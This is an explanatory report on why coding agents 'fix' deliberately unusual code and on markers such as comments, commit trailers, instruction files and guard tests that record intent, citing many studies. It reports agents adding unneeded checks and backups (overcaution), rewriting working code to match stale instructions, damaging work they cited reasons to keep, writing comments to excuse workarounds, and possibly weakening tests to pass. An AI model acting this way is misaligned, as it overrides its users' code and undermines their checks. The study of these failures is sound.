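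Scan-and-fix agents are especially likely to run into deliberately vulnerable programs. OpenHands describes how to build such an agent. A user points it to a repository or uploads a security scanner's report, and the agent analyses the vulnerabilities, writes fixes and opens pull requests. Users can also schedule scans. The user is left to review the fixes, and the workflow has no step for checking whether a vulnerability is deliberate. The scanner's report on a deliberately vulnerable program may be accurate, so the agent can't tell which vulnerabilities are deliberate by confirming that they are real.

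According to OWASP, Juice Shop's maintainers receive a significant number of pull requests with unwanted fixes from people trying out security scanners or other automated tools. The maintainers label these as spam and ban the sender indefinitely from the whole Juice Shop organisation on GitHub, without further warning, even if it was an accident. They also require everyone to disclose any use of AI. OWASP doesn't report how many of the unwanted pull requests come from coding agents. Anyone who finds a hole the project doesn't yet track is welcome to open an issue.

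The same fix can be correct in a copy of the program. In *Challenge S-02*, a training exercise that uses Juice Shop, participants practice by choosing at least three scanner alerts and fixing them with GitHub's AI tools, each in its own pull request. A repair becomes a false fix if the participant or the agent sends the pull request to the original project. This is an easy mistake to make because a pull request from a forked copy goes to the original by default.

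Nobody seems to have measured how often agents repair deliberately broken fixtures, fuzz inputs or teaching programs.

### Marking things that are meant to be broken

A comment is often the simplest way to explain odd code, but many deliberately broken files can't contain one. Standard JSON doesn't allow comments, and adding any text to a fuzz input changes what it tests. Projects therefore explain these files elsewhere.

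| Marker | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| File or directory name | `invalid-registry/` in Riteway | Visible whenever an agent lists or opens the file | Has little room for a reason |
| README | Riteway's list of fixtures | Can explain which error each file should cause | An agent may open the file without reading it |
| Expected-failure tag | `xfail(strict=True)` in pytest | The testing tool enforces it | Works only for tests |
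| Exclusion list | Paths that a formatter or scanner has to skip | Stops automatic tools before they act | Doesn't stop an agent from editing the file directly |

Names for test files work best when they follow a rule. In Seriot's *JSON Parsing Test Suite*, a parser must accept files whose names start with `y_` and reject those whose names start with `n_`. An agent that knows the rule can tell what each file is for without opening it.

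Agents may also need an explanation of a test's tags. CleverAgents (2026) has an instruction file for an agent that repairs tests. A test with the tag `@tdd_expected_fail` passes while its bug exists and fails once somebody fixes the bug. The agent's instructions are not to "fix" such a test while it is passing. If the test starts to fail, the agent should check whether the related issue was recently closed and, if so, remove only that tag, because the tags that link the test to the issue are permanent.

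An exclusion list can keep scheduled scans from sending the agent alerts about a teaching program. But an exclusion without a stated reason can look like neglect. An agent asked to improve a company's security scanning might remove it, and the next scan would then report the program's deliberate vulnerabilities.

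## Comments and commit history as records of intent

An intent marker is anything in a repository that records that a piece of code is deliberate. The most common kind is a comment beside the code, which an agent will usually read when it opens the file. The commit history can hold a longer explanation, but the agent has to look for it.

### The parts of a good comment

Take the earlier example of a half-second delay for a payment provider's server. Suppose the provider is called PayCo and the delay comes before each refund. A worried developer might write this:

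```python
# Do not touch.
time.sleep(0.5)
```

A comment that only warns against changing a line shows that somebody cared about it, but without a reason, nobody can judge whether the line should still be there. It is also unclear whether the number, the function or the line's position has to stay the same.

| Part | Possible wording | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| What looks wrong | This delay looks unnecessary but is deliberate. | Assuming that someone left it in by accident |
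| Why it is there | PayCo rejects requests less than 0.4 seconds apart. | Keeping the line but defeating its purpose |
| What breaks without it | Rejected refunds are lost without an error. | Relying on the absence of errors |
| How to check | Run `payco_burst.py`, which sends requests with no delay. | Relying on a reason that is out of date |
| When to remove it | Delete the delay once that script passes. | Keeping the delay forever |

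Together, they fit into four lines:

```python
# Deliberate delay: PayCo rejects requests less than 0.4 seconds apart,
# and the rejected refunds are lost without an error.
# To check, run payco_burst.py, which sends requests with no delay.
# Delete the delay once that script passes.
time.sleep(0.5)
```

The reason is the most important part of the comment. Suppose an agent speeds up the refunds by sending them from four processes at once. It has obeyed the original comment by leaving the line alone, but four requests can now reach PayCo at the same moment. An agent that knows about the 0.4-second limit might notice the problem. It could also replace the delay with something better, such as a shared queue that spaces out requests from all four processes.

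Many comments can be shorter. For example, "`==` could leak the token through timing" is probably enough beside the `compare_digest` call in the login module. The last two parts matter most when the reason depends on someone else's system.

### Markers for tools and for agents

Some markers are instructions to software. A linter is a tool that reports suspicious code, and developers can turn off its warnings one line at a time:

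```python
# Importing this module registers the payment plugins.
import shop.plugins  # noqa: F401
```

`F401` is the linter's code for an unused import, and `noqa` suppresses that warning on this line. An agent asked to clear all the linter's warnings therefore won't see one here, but an agent that looks for unused imports itself could still delete the line. The `noqa` marker doesn't include a reason, and developers also use it to hide real problems, so the comment above it is still necessary.

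A few suppressions also show when they are no longer needed. In TypeScript, `@ts-expect-error` hides an error on the next line, but causes one if that line has no error to hide. It works much like a strict expected-failure marker on a test. `@ts-ignore` also hides errors, but gives no warning when it is no longer needed.

*Four Comment Markers for AI-Era Codebases* (2026), a draft convention, proposes markers for people and agents:

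- `# keep` protects a comment from deletion.
- `# why` explains code that looks wrong but is intentional.
- `# ssot` marks the "single source of truth" for a value or list.
- `# sync` marks a copy that has to match a source elsewhere.

In one example, a timeout is set to 37 seconds, and the `why` comment records that the load balancer drops idle connections after 60. A project would define the markers in its instruction file, and a text search could list them all.

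The evidence for the convention is four damaging changes from 60 days of history in one codebase of about 200,000 lines. One of them deleted a constant that nothing used yet because it was reserved for a planned feature. The evidence includes no test of whether the markers affect what agents do. As defined, `keep` protects only the comment, so an agent could obey it and still change the code. The suggested instruction for `why` is never to remove it, which would preserve the comment even after its reason no longer applied.

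### How models respond to comments

No published study appears to have tested whether coding agents obey comments such as "intentional" or "do not change". Most of the research on comments tested models that could reply only once and couldn't run anything.

Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* that the same code can be right or wrong depending on what its author wanted. For example, `return sorted(list)` is correct if capital letters should be sorted separately from lower-case ones, but a bug if they shouldn't.

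Vitale and colleagues tested whether comments help models fix buggy Java methods. GPT-3.5 wrote five short comments for each method, covering what it does, why it exists, how it works, how to use it and what should always be true of it. The researchers trained two small models on methods with and without such comments, and also tested GPT-4.1 without further training. They counted how often the output exactly matched the developers' fix.

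| Model | No comments | Comments based on the fixed code | Comments based on the buggy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+, trained without comments | 3.26% | 3.73% | 2.92% |
| CodeT5+, trained with comments | 2.78% | 9.80% | 2.67% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, trained without comments | 5.57% | 7.90% | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder, trained with comments | 5.09% | 12.77% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.11% | 8.63% | – |

(The percentages are low partly because a correct fix with different wording didn't count.)

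Comments based on the fixed code helped every model, but they could give away the answer. This may be why the two trained models relied most on the comments about how the method works. Even without those comments, CodeT5+ produced 91% more exact fixes than with no comments. Comments based on the buggy code described the bug as if it were correct and slightly reduced the number of fixes.

Comments about why a method exists mattered less than comments about how it works, but every method in the test had a bug, so the results don't show which kind of comment would best stop a model from editing correct code.

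*Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared comments that give reasons with comments that describe the code. Among 13 models, those that were better at programming gave reasons somewhat more often, but the correlation was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The accuracy of the comments mattered much more. In another experiment, the researchers took comments that strong models had written for programming problems and placed them at the start of weaker models' answers. Comments from correct solutions raised the share of problems solved by an average of 17.2 percentage points. The gain disappeared when another model altered the algorithm's name or one key step in the comments. Qwen3-8B solved 53.6% of one set of problems without these comments, 70.8% with the correct ones and 48.2% with the altered ones. This experiment also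 tested single replies, and the models were writing new code. But it suggests that comments help mainly by giving the model correct and specific information.

Wrong comments can mislead models even when the code is clear. *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked 17 models to predict the output of Python programs after adding comments that contradicted the code. Accuracy fell by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Telling models that answered immediately to ignore comments hardly helped. On the harder of two question sets, GPT-4o scored 64.5% without misleading comments, 45.7% with them, and 45.9% when also told to ignore comments.

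Reasoning step by step helped more, reducing the average loss from about 24% of a model's original accuracy to 15%. Results for models trained to reason varied widely. A plausible but false hint about the answer lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by less than one point on the harder questions, but lowered o3-mini's by 28 points at high effort. These models are now old, and an agent could have run the programs. Running the code is less useful when the comment is about something outside the repository, such as PayCo's server.

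*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence about agents. It studied unnecessary precautions, such as extra checks, backups and repeated tests. Eight models running in Claude Code or Codex worked on 200 pairs of tasks, in 9,600 runs total. The tasks in each pair differed by one fact that made a precaution unnecessary, for instance that the program could regenerate its data. The fact was always a plain statement, never an order such as "do not add checks". The table shows how often agents took the precaution anyway.

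| What the fact established | Where it usually was | Without the fact | With the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem could not occur | Repository | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Someone or something else would handle it | Repository | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| How much checking the user wanted | User's request | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user had accepted the risk | User's request | 54.0% | 19.3% |

Facts in the user's request made a large difference, while facts in the repository made little. This suggests that comments may not help much, since they are part of the repository. But the two groups contained different kinds of facts, so location may not explain the gap. The averages also don't separate comments from other parts of the repository, and making an unnecessary backup is a different mistake from making a false fix.

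*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents respond to explicit requests. When the request stated how much testing to do, four newer models exceeded that amount in 3 to 21% of runs. When it didn't, they did more than the task needed in 64 to 98% of runs. If a developer knows about an odd line, it may therefore help to mention it in the request as well as in a comment, though nobody has tested this for deliberately unusual code.

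### Confident comments on code that is wrong

An agent that trusts comments is more likely to keep deliberate code, but it will also keep bugs that somebody has confidently explained. Suppose an online shop's code contains this function:

```python
# Intentional: no permission check, because only admin pages call this.
def delete_order(order_id):
    database.delete("orders", order_id)
```

The comment was accurate when somebody wrote it. A year later, another developer lets customers cancel their orders by calling the same function from a customer page, so customers can now delete each other's orders. An agent reviewing the shop's security might read the word "intentional" and leave the function unfixed. An agent that ignored all such comments would add the permission check, but it might also delete the delay for PayCo.

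The agent can avoid both errors by checking whether the comment is true. Here, it could search for callers of `delete_order` and find the customer page. If the comment had been "Intentional: do not add a permission check", the agent would have had nothing to check and could only have obeyed or disobeyed. A checkable reason is better than a prohibition because it protects the code while the reason holds and helps expose the problem when it no longer does.

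Some evidence from instruction files suggests that reasons help agents decide what to remove. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent shortened the instruction files of real projects, with or without comments giving a reconstructed reason for each instruction. With the comments, the agent cut more text, yet models using the resulting files satisfied more of the projects' constraints (44.2%, compared with 37.6% without the comments). The comments apparently helped the agent tell which instructions were no longer needed. The experiment covered only 11 projects and ran once.

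Agents don't always act on a good reason, even when they have read it. In CAVE-Bench, agents sometimes cited the recorded evidence for keeping correct work and then damaged it anyway. Agents also write confident comments, as they did to excuse their workarounds during the translation of Bun. As they write more code, the word "intentional" will become weaker evidence that a person made a decision, but a reason that anyone can check will still be useful whoever wrote it.

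### What the commit history can supply

If an odd line has no comment, an agent or developer can trace its history:

1. Run `git blame`, which lists the commit that last changed each line, with its author and date.
2. If that commit only reformatted or moved the line, search further back. For example, `git log -S "sleep(0.5)"` finds commits that added or removed that text.
3. Read the commit's message and its other changes. A test added in the same commit may show what the line is for.
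4. Follow any link to an issue or pull request, where people may have discussed the problem.

An agent that can't reach the project's website has to stop after the third step. Even so, checking the history seems worthwhile. In FixedBench, Sonnet 4.6 checked it about twice as often in runs where it correctly left the code alone as in other runs, although this doesn't prove that checking led to the correct decision.

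A commit message often contains only part of the explanation for a change. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied 63 commits from five popular Java projects. The researchers read each commit's message, the related issues, pull requests and reviews, and the comments in the code it changed. The table shows how many of the commits had each kind of information.

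| Information | In the commit message | Anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| What the change was meant to achieve | 60 | 61 |
| Why it was needed | 10 | 34 |
| Alternatives that people considered | 0 | 9 |
| Side effects | 0 | 2 |
| Constraints on how to make the change | 0 | 0 |

The missing information is what an agent would most need to recognise deliberate code. The PayCo limit, for example, is both the reason for the delay and a constraint on any replacement. For 29 of the 63 commits, Sun and colleagues found no explanation anywhere of why the change was needed. Only three of 68 sets of comments inside the code contained any of the reasoning behind the change. The sample left out very large commits and those that mixed unrelated changes, where reasons may be even harder to find.

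One commit message in OkHttp, a library for web requests, was just "Dropping ALPN support" (ALPN helps two computers agree on which protocol to use). A comment at the top of the file mentioned a bug in Android 4.4. Two issue reports explained that a function behind ALPN support could crash programs, and one listed other possible solutions. The commit message alone wasn't enough to reconstruct all of this.

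Sun and colleagues built Argus, a tool that gathers such fragments. It collects the documents linked to a commit, has a language model pick out the sentences that explain the change, and writes a summary. On 50 commits that the researchers hadn't used to develop it, Argus found 93.2% of the relevant sentences, but only 51.4% of the sentences it picked were relevant. Twelve Java programmers who tried the summaries found them useful for understanding unfamiliar changes. But Argus can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down, and readers might mistake a guess in a fluent summary for a documented reason.

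### The Lore proposal

Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, proposes recording more of these reasons when developers or agents make a commit. Git already supports trailers, which are labelled lines at the end of a commit message that software can search. Lore defines nine labels, all optional. For the PayCo delay, a message might look like this:

```
Stop losing refunds when PayCo rejects rapid requests

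Constraint: PayCo needs at least 0.4 seconds between requests
Rejected: Retry failed refunds | PayCo paid some of them twice
Directive: Keep the delay until payco_burst.py passes
Not-tested: Several processes sending refunds at once
```

The `Rejected` line could stop an agent from replacing the delay with retries, which might otherwise seem an obvious improvement. The `Not-tested` line warns of the risk of sending refunds from several processes. Stetsenko's own example includes a directive stating that the code catches a wide range of errors intentionally, and that developers should not narrow the range without first checking how the outside service behaves.

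Agents would write most of these messages, since the task session already contains what they tried and rejected. Stetsenko acknowledges that people might approve poor messages without reading them properly. Before editing a file, an agent would run a command to list past decisions about it. An agent that skipped this step would get no benefit from the messages, so a critical constraint still needs a comment beside the code.

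Stetsenko considers commit messages more reliable than comments because they stay attached to the change they describe and nobody can quietly edit them later. But that permanence also makes them harder to correct. If PayCo repairs its server, a developer can delete the delay and its comment together, but the old directive remains in the commit history. Lore includes a command to flag constraints that may be out of date, though somebody still has to check whether they are.

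Lore is untested. Stetsenko suggests having two teams work on the same project for six months, one with Lore and one with ordinary commit messages. The trial would measure how often agents complete their tasks and how often they suggest an approach that someone has already rejected. But with only one team using each method, it couldn't separate the effect of Lore from other differences between the teams.

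## Instruction files and tests that protect deliberate code

A comment protects code only if the agent reads it. A warning in the instruction file reaches the agent before it opens any code. A test can catch a bad edit even if the agent has read neither the comment nor the warning.

### How instructions and code reach the model

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message just after the system prompt. Claude Code tells the model that these instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior" and that it must follow them exactly. Codex CLI also puts AGENTS.md in a user message, but without that emphasis. The model sees the project's code, including its comments, only when the agent opens a file, and then as tool output.

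AI companies train models to rank these sources. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a "chain of command" for resolving conflicting instructions, and Xu and Wu point out that it gives tool output no authority of its own. The ranking is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in a web page or file that the agent will read. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) released training data that strengthens the ranking. GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests of such conflicts rose from 84.1% to 94.1% after training on this data.

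The ranking matters for intent markers. Suppose AGENTS.md contains the rule "Never use `sleep` in production code", and a comment beside the PayCo delay says to keep it. The rule is an instruction and the comment is only tool output, so an agent might well delete the delay. The comment can still persuade the agent by giving a good reason, but it can't overrule the file. A safer approach is to put the exception in the rule itself:

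```
- Never use `sleep` in production code, except in `refunds.py`.
  PayCo rejects refund requests less than 0.4 seconds apart.
```

### When the instruction file is out of date

The same ranking causes trouble when the file is wrong. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents projects in which a written standard contradicted the working code. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard on every disputed point, even when it required worse code, such as storing money as floating-point numbers instead of whole cents.

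A further test measured how often agents chose the better of two conventions. Agents chose it every time when given a correct standard, and 33% of the time when they had no standard and could only pick it up from the existing code. They never chose it when given an outdated standard, so an outdated standard was worse than none.

Xu and Wu studied this problem in more detail in October 2026. They built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature involved four or five choices, each between two conventions, such as `print` and `logging`. The existing code consistently used one convention, and the instruction file called for the other. For each of the 16 kinds of choice, the instruction file called for one convention in some projects and the opposite convention in others, so a model's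 own preferences could not explain the results.

Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) each attempted every project twice under two conditions, for 320 runs. In the first condition, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code.

Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 final replies, but usually treated the code as wrong. Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict, and in 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file. These rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. In one project, the agent replaced a type called `Column` with plain text constants, and the original tests could no longer import it. Xu and Wu restored the original tests after each run, and the tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs with rewrites.

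In the second condition, Xu and Wu told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" if documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. They added this instruction as one sentence in the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects.

| | Claude Code, without the sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex CLI, without the sentence | Codex CLI, with it |
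|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to models ranking instructions above tool output. The sentence made following the code an instruction too, so its success fits this explanation. But the experiment didn't vary how the code reached the model, so it doesn't rule out other causes.

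The results come from small Python projects in which the instruction file was always the outdated source, so following the code was always right. In a real project, the code may be wrong, and a rule that code outranks documentation can then protect bugs. For example, if an instruction file correctly calls for whole cents but one old module uses floating-point numbers, the added sentence could lead an agent to copy the old module's mistake.

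An agent that follows existing code could also interfere with planned changes. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules in instruction files about which parts of a project may use which others. At least 33 (18%) were already broken on the day they were written, mostly by older code. Some of these rules described a change in progress. One project had a rule against importing the MUI library because the team was removing it, but the code still imported it in 132 places. An agent that followed that code would import it again.

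Ghimire and Damian suggest that such rules should state the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. The MUI rule might become "New code must not import MUI. Old screens still use it until we replace them." An agent can then follow the rule without treating the old screens as mistakes.

Simple facts in these files are more reliable. Ghimire and Damian estimate that only 2.2% of references to files and folders were wrong. When a later change made a reference outdated, somebody corrected it in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit. References that nobody corrected straight away tended to stay wrong.

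### How reliably agents follow written rules

An agent may not follow even a correct instruction file. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks with rules in several places, and checked each rule separately. The table shows how often the models followed the rules.

| Where the rule was | Share followed |
|---|---|
| Description of a tool | 83.1% |
| Project file, such as CLAUDE.md | 79.1% |
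| Description of a skill (reusable instructions for one kind of task) | 78.6% |
| System prompt | 73.6% |
| User's request | 54.5% |

These figures don't show where it is best to put a rule, because different places held different rules. Every scored rule in the users' requests went against what models usually do, which probably explains much of the low figure for those requests.

All 12 models scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on following rules that went against their usual behaviour than they did overall. This is a concern for deliberately unusual code because a rule such as "keep the misspelling" goes against that behaviour.

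The exact percentages are uncertain. GPT-5.2 helped judge most of the results, and when Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample, the two models agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 comparable cases.

A separate test gave nine older models contradictory rules in two different places. The models followed rules in system prompts, project files and user requests about equally often, and usually followed all three over rules in descriptions of tools and skills. A line in AGENTS.md may therefore influence a model about as much as a user's request, at least for the simple style rules in this test, so a developer can't assume that a request will override an old line in the file.

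Agents respond to specific instructions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 438 Python tasks with and without instruction files. Agents used `uv`, a tool for installing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't.

But the files didn't significantly change how many tasks the agents solved. Files written by models raised costs by 20% or more, and those written by developers raised them by up to 19%. Descriptions of the project's layout didn't help agents find the right code faster. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the file to requirements that agents need and can't find elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions. An explanation of deliberately odd code fits this advice well if an agent could damage the code before seeing a comment that explains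 it.

### Why instruction files keep growing

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the number of instructions in an instruction file more than tripled over its lifetime. Maintainers rarely removed instructions one at a time. About two thirds of the instructions that disappeared did so when somebody cut at least 75% of a file at once, and the file usually started growing again afterward.

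The paper's explanation is that people forget why an instruction is there and are afraid to delete it. This fits the evidence that people were less likely to delete older instructions, and that they deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's.

Testing whether an instruction is needed by removing it can mislead when two instructions prevent the same mistake. Removing either one does no harm, so both look unnecessary, but removing both brings the mistake back. A complete test would have to try every combination, and the median file had 39 instructions, which gives about 550 billion combinations (2³⁹). If each instruction comes with its reason, a maintainer can instead check whether that reason still holds.

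In a controlled experiment, a model maintained a list of instructions for another model, using reports of the second model's mistakes. After 51 rounds without recorded reasons, the list was 211.3% longer than the reference list. With reasons, it was 1.4% longer and worked equally well. In a shorter version of the experiment, maintainers given reasons from unrelated tasks also kept their lists short, but the second model then met fewer of the requirements, apparently because a wrong reason can lead a maintainer to delete useful instructions.

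This supports the earlier finding that reasons help agents prune real instruction files. But *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), a census of 22,854 popular repositories, found that 74% of instructions to agents gave no reason. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* also recommends that a person approve deletions and that automatic pruning leave safety-related instructions alone, because an agent may remove an instruction whose reason still holds.

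### Turning written rules into checks

Some rules can become programs that check the agent's work. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that reads an instruction file and uses language models to write a check for each suitable rule. Some checks look for forbidden patterns in the code or for imports between parts that should stay separate. Others intercept commands. If the file forbids `npm run compile`, for example, the tool blocks the command and shows the agent the rule it broke.

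Sharma tested this on 300 Python tasks with GPT-5.2. The agent had the instruction file in every condition.

| Feedback to the agent | Final patches that broke no checked rule | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Comments from a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The first column favours ContextCov, because its own checks decided whether a patch had broken a rule. The rise in solved tasks is better evidence that the checks were useful, or at least that they didn't hinder the agent. The instruction files may also have been easier to turn into checks than ordinary ones, because a language model wrote them from each project's documentation.

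Strict checks could cause false fixes. When Sharma ran the checks on the projects' existing code, they raised 5,435 alarms. People reviewed 384 of these and judged about 83% to be real violations and the rest false alarms. Even a real violation may be a deliberate exception. If a check for `sleep` covered the whole repository, it would report the PayCo delay every time, and an agent told to clear all violations would probably remove the delay. ContextCov can check only changed lines, and developers can edit its checks to allow exceptions. They should do both before letting an agent act on the results.

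### Writing a guard test

A guard test is an automatic check that fails when someone changes deliberately unusual code. Its failure message should include what the code is supposed to do and why, since the agent will probably read the message just before deciding what to do next.

The simplest guard tests check an unusual output. The shop from the earlier example has to send addresses to its warehouse under the misspelled name `adress`:

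```python
def test_warehouse_spelling():
    order = export_order(SAMPLE_ORDER)
    assert "adress" in order, (
        "Keep the spelling 'adress'. The warehouse's program looks for it "
        "and rejects every order without it."
    )
```

In that example, the agent corrected the spelling in both the code and an ordinary test. It would learn from this message why the test requires a spelling that looks wrong.

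A guard test for speed should compare the odd code with a plain version on the same machine. A fixed time limit may be so generous that it misses a large slowdown, or so tight that the test fails on a slower computer. Suppose `fast_min` uses bit operations to avoid branches, and `plain_min` does the same job in the obvious way:

```python
def test_fast_min_speed():
    fast, plain = median_times(fast_min, plain_min, RANDOM_DATA)
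    assert plain / fast > 1.2, (
        "fast_min uses odd bit operations to save time on random data. "
        "If you have changed it, restore it and run this test again. "
        "If the original is no faster than plain_min, ask about removing it."
    )
```

Here `median_times` would run the two functions alternately and return the median time for each. The second sentence of the message matters because if an agent has just simplified `fast_min`, the two versions will take about the same time, and the agent could wrongly conclude that the trick no longer helps. The test should run on the target processor and allow for normal variation in timing.

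For a pinned dependency, a test can check the installed version:

```python
from importlib.metadata import version

def test_fitlib_version():
    assert version("fitlib") == "2.4.1", (
        "Version 3 treats missing values differently and would change "
        "our 2025 table. Keep 2.4.1 until we replace the table (issue 412)."
    )
```

This test is reliable only on a fresh installation. If an agent edits the requirements file but doesn't reinstall anything, the old version is still there and the test passes. The research group could add a second test that recalculates the table and checks that every digit is unchanged, which is the purpose of the pin. That test would also catch changes in the results that `fitlib` didn't cause.

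After writing a guard test, the developer should make the edit it is meant to prevent and confirm that the test fails. Otherwise the test may be checking the wrong thing.

### What guard tests can't do

An agent can edit the test as well as the code. The test's failure message is tool output, so the model may give it less weight than an instruction to make all the tests pass. An instruction file can forbid weakening a test to make it pass, but Zarzycki found that only 4.9% of the instruction files with rules about writing tests did so.

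Keeping a copy of the tests that the agent can't change is a more reliable defence. Xu and Wu restored the original tests before judging each run, and a project can do the same by taking its guard tests from the main branch before checking a proposed change. It can also require a person to approve any edit to the folder that contains them.

Other limits are harder to remove:

- A guard test covers only the behaviour that its author thought of. The test for `adress` would pass if an agent changed the date format that the warehouse also depends on.
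- It usually can't tell when an outside reason has expired. If the warehouse replaces its program, the test will keep enforcing the old spelling.
- It can turn a mistake into a requirement. If the developer was wrong about the warehouse, the test will protect a real typo.
- It has no effect if nobody runs it. Speed tests are especially easy to leave out because they are slow and need suitable hardware.

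### Comparing four kinds of protection

Required human review means a named person must approve changes to certain files before the project accepts them. This protection takes the most work, but it can cover questions that no test can answer, such as whether a library's new licence is acceptable.

| Protection | What it can catch | Upkeep | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | An edit by an agent that reads the comment and accepts its reason | Low, if developers update it with the code | The reason no longer holds, or somebody copies the comment to code it doesn't fit |
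| Instruction file | A mistake the agent could make without opening the odd code, such as running a formatter on test data | Moderate, because somebody has to prune it and resolve conflicts | The code changes but the rule stays, and agents follow the rule |
| Guard test | Any edit that changes the tested behaviour | Low for an output format, high for speed or an outside system | The test keeps enforcing behaviour that nobody needs |
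| Required human review | An edit that needs judgement, including a change to a guard test | High, because each change takes a person's time | Files move outside the protected folders, or reviewers leave |

The right combination of protections depends on how an agent is likely to damage the code. For the `adress` field, a comment and a guard test are probably enough if changes to the test require review. Deliberately broken JSON files can't contain comments, so a line in the instruction file is more useful. If a version is pinned because of a licence, a test can detect a change to the pin, but a person still has to decide whether to allow it.

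## Measuring how often agents mistake deliberate code for bugs

No published benchmark appears to test whether coding agents leave deliberately unusual code alone, so there is no direct estimate of how often they make false fixes or how much a comment or guard test helps. The closest evidence comes from agents that search for bugs and report them without editing anything. When such an agent reports a bug in behaviour the maintainers intended, it has made the misjudgement that leads to a false fix.

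### Bug reports about intended behaviour

*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that looks for bugs in Python libraries. The agent reads a function's code and documentation and infers a property that should always hold, for example that a sorting function returns a list in order. It then tests the property on many generated inputs and reports any failure it classifies as a real bug.

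The agent ran on more than 100 packages with Claude Opus 4.1 and produced 984 reports. Maaz and colleagues checked 50 of the reports and judged that 56% described real bugs. Only 32% described real bugs that they would have reported to the maintainers.

Maaz and colleagues sent five of the more interesting findings to maintainers. One was about `easter()`, a function in the `python-dateutil` library. The agent had assumed that Easter always falls on a Sunday, but when asked for a date in the Julian calendar, the function returned dates that fell on other weekdays in some years. The maintainers replied that this was intended. In 2024, for example, most Orthodox churches celebrated Easter on Sunday 5 May, which is 22 April in the Julian calendar. Python's dates follow the Gregorian calendar, in which 22 April 2024 was a Monday. Changing the function to return a Sunday would have made the Julian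 date wrong. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property to test.

Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, give a rough idea of how common this mistake is. They studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and found 3,000 that involved AI. Maintainers rejected about 600 of these, 25.38% of them partly or wholly because the software was behaving as expected. That is about 150 reports, or roughly 5% of all the AI-involved reports and 10% of those with a clear verdict.

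This isn't a false-fix rate either. In most of the 3,000 reports, a person had run into the problem and used AI to diagnose it or write it up, so the misunderstanding may have been the person's. "Expected behaviour" also covers ordinary code that a user misunderstood.

*One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) describes a tool that flagged 22,568 possible violations of programming rules in the Linux kernel. Some of the rejected findings involved code that broke a rule on purpose. In one case, maintainers explained that a failure was unlikely so early in the program's start-up, and that the module would exit if one occurred.

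### Why the published rates can't be compared

Other studies report much higher accuracy than 56%. In *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), ten models searched 20 repositories for bugs. A panel of models then judged 100 findings from each of nine of the ten models, and confirmed 85% of the findings on which it reached a verdict. The confirmed share ranged from 64% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

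To confirm a bug, the panel had to demonstrate it on realistic input. A demonstration shows that the behaviour occurs, but not that anyone considers it wrong. The Easter report could have passed this test, because it is easy to find a year in which the function returns a Monday.

One of the paper's authors also graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. The author was unsure about 43 findings, 35 of which the panel had confirmed. Where both reached a verdict, they agreed 93% of the time, and in all nine disagreements the panel had confirmed a finding that the author rejected. The 85% is therefore probably higher than the share maintainers would accept.

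About 10% of the agents' findings were in the category "missing rejection of invalid input", in which a program accepts data it should refuse. Whether to refuse such data is often the maintainers' choice. Bun's developers, for instance, chose to keep ignoring a leftover byte at the end of a text.

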